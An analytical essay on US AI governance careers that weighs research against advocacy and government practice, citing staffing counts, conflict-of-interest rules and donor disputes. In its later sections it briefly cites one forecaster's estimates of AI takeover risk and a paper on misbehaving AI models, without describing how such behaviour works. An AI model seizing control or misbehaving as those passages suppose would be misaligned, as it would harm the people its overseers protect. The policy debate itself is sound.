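The Commerce Department chose Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, its centre for testing AI models. While he was still onboarding, the department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

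Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports more bluntly that the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The two reports differ on whether he had started, and the department has not confirmed the motive. Fall's tenure was also short. He resigned in July, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director.

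Civil service jobs have long offered more protection from politics, but that is changing for some of them. A 2026 rule from the Office of Personnel Management lets agencies quickly remove people from certain career posts for misconduct, poor performance or intentionally subverting presidential directives. Hiring for these posts is still supposed to be nonpartisan, but people removed from them cannot appeal through the usual procedures. A researcher giving up a secure job may want to check whether the new one falls under this rule.

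Researchers who become officials also lose much of their freedom to speak. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that people treat whatever a staffer says as the view of "The White House". His office was legally an agency, so opponents could request his official messages under the Freedom of Information Act, and he had to fill in a three-page form for every event he wanted to attend. In August 2026 Pete Waterman, who directs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. A think-tank analyst could have made the same point without much risk, but FedScoop reports that the post led to Waterman being temporarily placed on administrative leave.

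US conflict-of-interest law restricts people both when they enter government and after they leave. Title 18 of the US Code bars executive branch officials from taking part in particular matters that affect their own financial interests or those of an organisation that employs them, so someone arriving from an AI company may have to sell shares or stay out of some decisions. Former officials may never represent another party before the government on a specific case or contract that they worked on personally and substantially, and senior ones must wait at least a year before lobbying their old department. These rules don't stop former officials from publishing research, so a think tank is an easier next step than a lobbying job.

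### The dispute over donors and companies

In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained to federal agencies about AI specialists they had borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He argued that the specialists might be shaping policy to benefit their home organisations' funders, and that large AI companies were using them to pursue an anti-competitive agenda within government.

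Buchanan's case shows why people worry. The Washington Examiner reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of CSET's funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan then helped design the restrictions on chip exports to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep.

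Buchanan replied that he had followed all the legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He said that Congress passed the Act to bring academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts. The Examiner itself points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so a shared view doesn't show that anyone gave orders.

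The dates also count against the idea that Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was behind the chip policy. CSET began studying export controls in 2019, two years before he invested. Cruz's broader worry is harder to answer, because a donor who funds a think tank helps decide which experts are available when an administration needs them. That would be true even if Buchanan was entirely independent. The conflict-of-interest statute doesn't address this influence, since it covers the interests of an official's employer but not those of the employer's donors. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

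The same funder supports some of the advice on how to enter the field. 80,000 Hours discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. 80,000 Hours is therefore not a neutral judge of whether donor-backed routes into government are a good thing, though that doesn't make its advice wrong.

Republican programmes face a version of Cruz's objection too. According to OPM's launch statement, Tech Force participants work with senior managers who come directly from industry. An official quoted by Federal News Network said both government and companies benefit greatly when people move between them. Both probably do gain skills, but a manager who expects to return to a technology company has a reason to please it, just as an academic on loan to government has a reason to please their university's donors.

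Companies also gain from hiring former officials. Axios described Ball's move as giving OpenAI someone who knows government. Ball, who has often criticised both the industry and the government, said he wanted to help shape a new kind of institution. OpenAI's chief strategy officer said it would be good for the company if they sometimes disagreed. Outsiders can judge that better if Ball keeps criticising OpenAI in public while he works there.

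## Which track needs more people?

Most of the recent advice about changing tracks tells researchers to move towards politics and government. In 2017 the usual advice was to do the research first, because nobody knew enough about what to ask officials to do. Much of the newer advice relies on a headcount that compares researchers with advocates, who try to persuade governments from outside. The headcount leaves out practitioners, so it can't show whether research or practice has the greater shortage of people.

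### The 2017 case for research first

Carrick Flynn, who then handled recruitment at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2017 that most policy implementation had to wait because the field's main questions were so tangled and poorly defined that hardly anyone could make progress on them. Flynn called the work of separating them "disentanglement research" and named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone who excelled at it. Until more of it was done, he thought, nobody could say whether governments should want a national AI laboratory, strict liability for AI accidents, or tighter intellectual property law for machine learning. A mistaken policy could last, because a legislature is unlikely to reverse a law it has just passed.

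Although he put research first, he steered most readers towards practice. He advised them to build up their skills and look for influential posts, especially in the US federal government, because the time to act might be short once the questions became clearer. Until then, he expected them to be able to do little. He didn't recommend research to everyone because few people could do disentanglement research, it was hard to tell in advance who they were, and the institutes had too few managers to take on many newcomers.

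In 2017, Brundage also expected practice to become critical only years later, and he favoured research over advocacy because advocates had few good proposals to promote. Flynn's post is now labelled "No longer endorsed". The US restricted chip exports and the European Union passed its AI Act before the field had settled its questions.

By 2026, 80,000 Hours was telling readers that implementation is "often a bigger bottleneck" than coming up with good ideas. Several experts have also warned the charity that much AI governance research may prove useless.

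Neither claim comes with numbers. The claim about implementation appears in a review that recommends government jobs, while the charity's review of research careers emphasises how much officials depend on outside researchers. Even if the warning about useless research is right, more research may still be worth doing. If one report in twenty improves an important rule and nobody can tell beforehand which one, getting it means writing all twenty. Whether they are worth writing depends on how much the one good report achieves and what the researchers would otherwise have done.

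### Counting researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe produced the headcount in 2025, when he ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group. He used the public websites of relevant organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted staff by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications and engagement as advocates. He split managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their teams or organisations did, and counted some people as half-time because they also worked on other subjects.

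He included only people who seemed to support some active governance of AI. He left out technical safety researchers, most professors and students, groups that mainly recruit or raise funds, and all government employees. He usually judged whether people worked on US issues by where their institution was based, which excluded British institutes such as GovAI, where he counted 32 full-time-equivalent research posts.

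The result was 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. To account for researchers who also do some advocacy, Green-Lowe then assumed that 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective per hour as professional advocates. This subtracts 20 full-time equivalents from research and adds 10 to advocacy, which leaves roughly 180 researchers and 65 advocates.

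He also left out two organisations that could have changed the total: Epoch AI, whose 22 staff mostly study trends in AI capabilities, and CAIP itself, whose ten staff he expected to need new jobs soon. The last two rows below add each group to his published figures, treating all of CAIP's staff as advocates.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
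| Green-Lowe's estimate | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Allowing for researchers' own advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |
| With CAIP's ten staff | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |

Researchers outnumber advocates by about three or four to one in every version, so the finding doesn't depend on these choices. But Green-Lowe used his own judgement about who belonged on the list, which he compiled in a few hours and calls approximate. He didn't publish it, partly because some organisations prefer a low profile, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. He also had an interest in the result, since most of the field's large donors had turned down his group, CAIP, which has since closed for lack of money.

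Green-Lowe excluded government employees because they aren't supposed to advocate for particular policies. For someone choosing between research and practice, this is the biggest gap in the data, since neither column includes a Commerce Department official who writes export rules or a congressional staffer who drafts bills.

Michael Dickens reached a similar view in a review of the field that the research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned. He thinks policy research has diminishing returns now that people have some idea of how to regulate AI, while few people write legislation or promote it. He also thinks research works best when there is plenty of time. Ideally the field would spend 10 to 20 years reaching a consensus and then advocate for it, but very powerful AI may arrive first.

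Dickens's review adds less independent evidence than it might seem to. He cites Green-Lowe's count for the shortage of advocates. He also chose to focus on advocacy before he listed projects, so he never compared the best advocacy projects with the best research projects. He spent three months on the review and says he has no background in policy. He reports that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default, and that he doesn't understand why they think so.

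### Does advocacy need the larger team?

Green-Lowe bases his case for moving people on the incentives of AI companies as well as on the count. The companies get most of the gains from releasing a model early but bear only part of the harm if it turns out to be dangerous. He argues that more knowledge won't change those incentives but laws could. Because advocates persuade officials to adopt such laws, he treats advocacy as the central task and research as support for it.

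Research that supports advocates is worth more when there are more advocates to use it. Similarly, a surveyor is useful to a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two would be foolish to have one of them survey full time. Because there are fewer than 60 advocates in the country, Green-Lowe thinks that as many academic researchers as possible should become advocates, and that the rest should write things advocates can use, such as draft bills.

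He ranks governance work by how many steps it is from changing the companies' incentives. Passing and enforcing laws changes those incentives directly. Persuading officials is one step away, drafting specific policies is two, commenting on proposals is three, and general theory is at least four. This ranking is awkward for his conclusion, because it puts policy practice in government closer to the goal than advocacy. Someone who already accepts the case for regulation and can get a job with the right congressional committee could work on the bill itself, while advocates would still have to persuade the members who vote on it.

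The staffing argument depends on how much the next researcher would add. Suppose that research helps only by making advocates more effective. With 56 advocates, one more researcher would do as much good as one more advocate by making each of the 56 about 1.8 per cent (1/56) more effective. With 1,000 advocates, 0.1 per cent would be enough. The number of existing researchers matters only if the next one would mostly repeat their work or tackle less useful questions, and a ratio of 3.6 to 1 doesn't show whether that is so.

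Many abstract papers probably don't make every advocate in the country 1.8 per cent more effective, but research also reaches decision-makers directly, as CSET's testimony to Congress did. Each additional audience makes it easier for a new researcher to contribute as much as a new advocate.

The value of one more advocate is uncertain too. CAIP held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. Yet a former employee who described this record wrote that nobody really knows what impact the group had. Green-Lowe estimates that the average congressional staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. More advocates might increase that time by raising interest in AI, or they might compete for it.

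He also thinks that a policy's quality matters less to its passage than the news and the strength of the coalition behind it. This is plausible, especially during a policy window, a short period when an issue is prominent and change becomes possible. It is less convincing as a claim about whether the policy then works. Green-Lowe puts arguments over computing thresholds three steps from the goal, yet a poorly chosen threshold weakened the first US chip controls within months. He would probably reply that analyzing thresholds became urgent only once officials had a rule to fix.

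### Political will

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for advocacy. Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that spends much of its time talking to policymakers, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He roughly estimates that the ratio of advocates to researchers should be closer to one to one, and perhaps three to one.

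Segerie argues that governments and companies already know of useful measures and don't apply them. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop customers from obtaining the sequences of dangerous organisms. The US government's AI Action Plan mentioned screening, but he notes that the law still didn't require it. He also cites SaferAI's 2024 ratings of how well companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent, while a company that adopted every best practice found in the industry would have scored 59 per cent.

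The difference between 35 and 59 per cent supports Segerie, since some company had already shown that those practices were possible. The remaining 41 points, which no company earned, are harder to interpret. Companies may not have wanted to make the effort, or nobody may have worked out how.

Segerie blames the inaction on ignorance. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risks from AI, basing this largely on his own meetings in Europe and at international bodies. For the US, he gives a count of 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed human-level AI or losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The rise might be due to advocacy or to AI systems becoming much harder to ignore.

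Segerie searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A commenter then used an AI model to read the submissions for meaning and found that 108 of them, or 7 per cent, raised concerns such as loss of control. Segerie accepted that his search had been too narrow, but still said that fewer than 1 per cent discussed extinction or anything comparable.

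He also tries to show how much political will could achieve, using estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt had put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as it is, and at about 7 per cent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. He later raised the lower figure to about 19 per cent. These are one forecaster's guesses, and Greenblatt commented that the reduction depends heavily on how well governments implement the agreement. Segerie replied that good implementation depends largely on political will. Good implementation also requires officials who can do the work, which is as much an argument for practitioners as for advocates.

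Other readers doubted that the known measures would be enough. One worried about future systems that keep learning after release, which could make many of today's safety tests unreliable. Segerie agreed that current methods might not work for much stronger AI, but thought governments should require them anyway, because incident reports and outside testing would show when they started to fail. This is a good reason to adopt measures that produce information, but someone would still have to invent replacements for the methods that fail.

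A professional advocate who broadly agreed with Segerie objected that advocacy also needs research. The commenter had relied on a great deal of audience data in corporate lobbying and warned that some messages put certain people off. Segerie's own list of useful research begins with how to convince people. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small effect. He concludes that the message should be repeated many times, but the result could equally justify looking for a better message before hiring many more people to deliver the current one.

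People disagree about whether to act now partly because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, worries that early regulation would lock in a poor approach. Segerie thinks the odds of an AI takeover may be about even, in which case delay is far more dangerous than a flawed law. Someone who puts the odds at 1 per cent has more reason to wait for better policy, and so to value research.

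### What more research could still do

Officials still don't know what tests a government should require before a company releases a model, or what kind of international body should govern AI. 80,000 Hours raises both questions in its case for research careers. Political will can't answer them. Congress had the will to pass its opioid laws, but deaths kept rising. A poll cited by 80,000 Hours found that 65 per cent of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but regulators would still have to work out what the rules should say.

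This is the best argument for more research, but it supports only some kinds. A study of how an inspector could check a particular safety test would help answer one of those questions, while another general survey of AI risks probably would not. There is also a risk that the research never ends. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2025 paper on standards of evidence, warns that opponents of regulation could use vague calls for better evidence to delay action. A researcher who wants officials to wait should be able to say which finding they should wait for.

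There is little evidence on how much officials use outside research. 80,000 Hours says researchers have real influence over what governments enact, but its main example, CSET, is a success story and can't show how often other institutes are ignored. Segerie cites figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory on 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Researchers seem to get little time with senior officials, at least in Brussels, though the figures don't cover what those officials and their staff read.

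Some of the clearest examples of influence combine research with persuasion. Segerie says he now uses one experimental paper on misbehaving AI models in all his presentations to policymakers, and that Ball changed some minds at a summit in Delhi with a report in hand. In a discussion of Green-Lowe's argument, a reader pointed to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that reached the US vice president, and said most of the effort behind it had gone into research. Green-Lowe replied that the main text was an advocacy document, with the research on secondary pages for anyone who wanted more. They could both be right, since the story attracted readers and the research gave them a reason to take it seriously.

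AI systems that can do research may ease the shortage of human researchers. Segerie expects AI to speed up technical safety work and some governance analysis, but not agreement, because people have to persuade one another. If he is right, the case for adding people to advocacy and practice will get stronger as AI improves. He gives no measurements to support this, and AI may also help advocates by preparing briefings and drafting bills.

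Automation and other later developments affect some research questions more than others. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that researchers should postpone many questions about the later stages of AI development, such as how to govern space or make deals with advanced AI agents, and concentrate on those that need an answer soon. One reply in a discussion of the paper estimates how far this should shift effort. It assumes that the value of an extra hour of work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done on it. On that assumption, a question with a 50 per cent chance of not needing an answer now should get half as much total work as an equally important one that can't wait. If the chance is 90 per cent, it should get a tenth as much.
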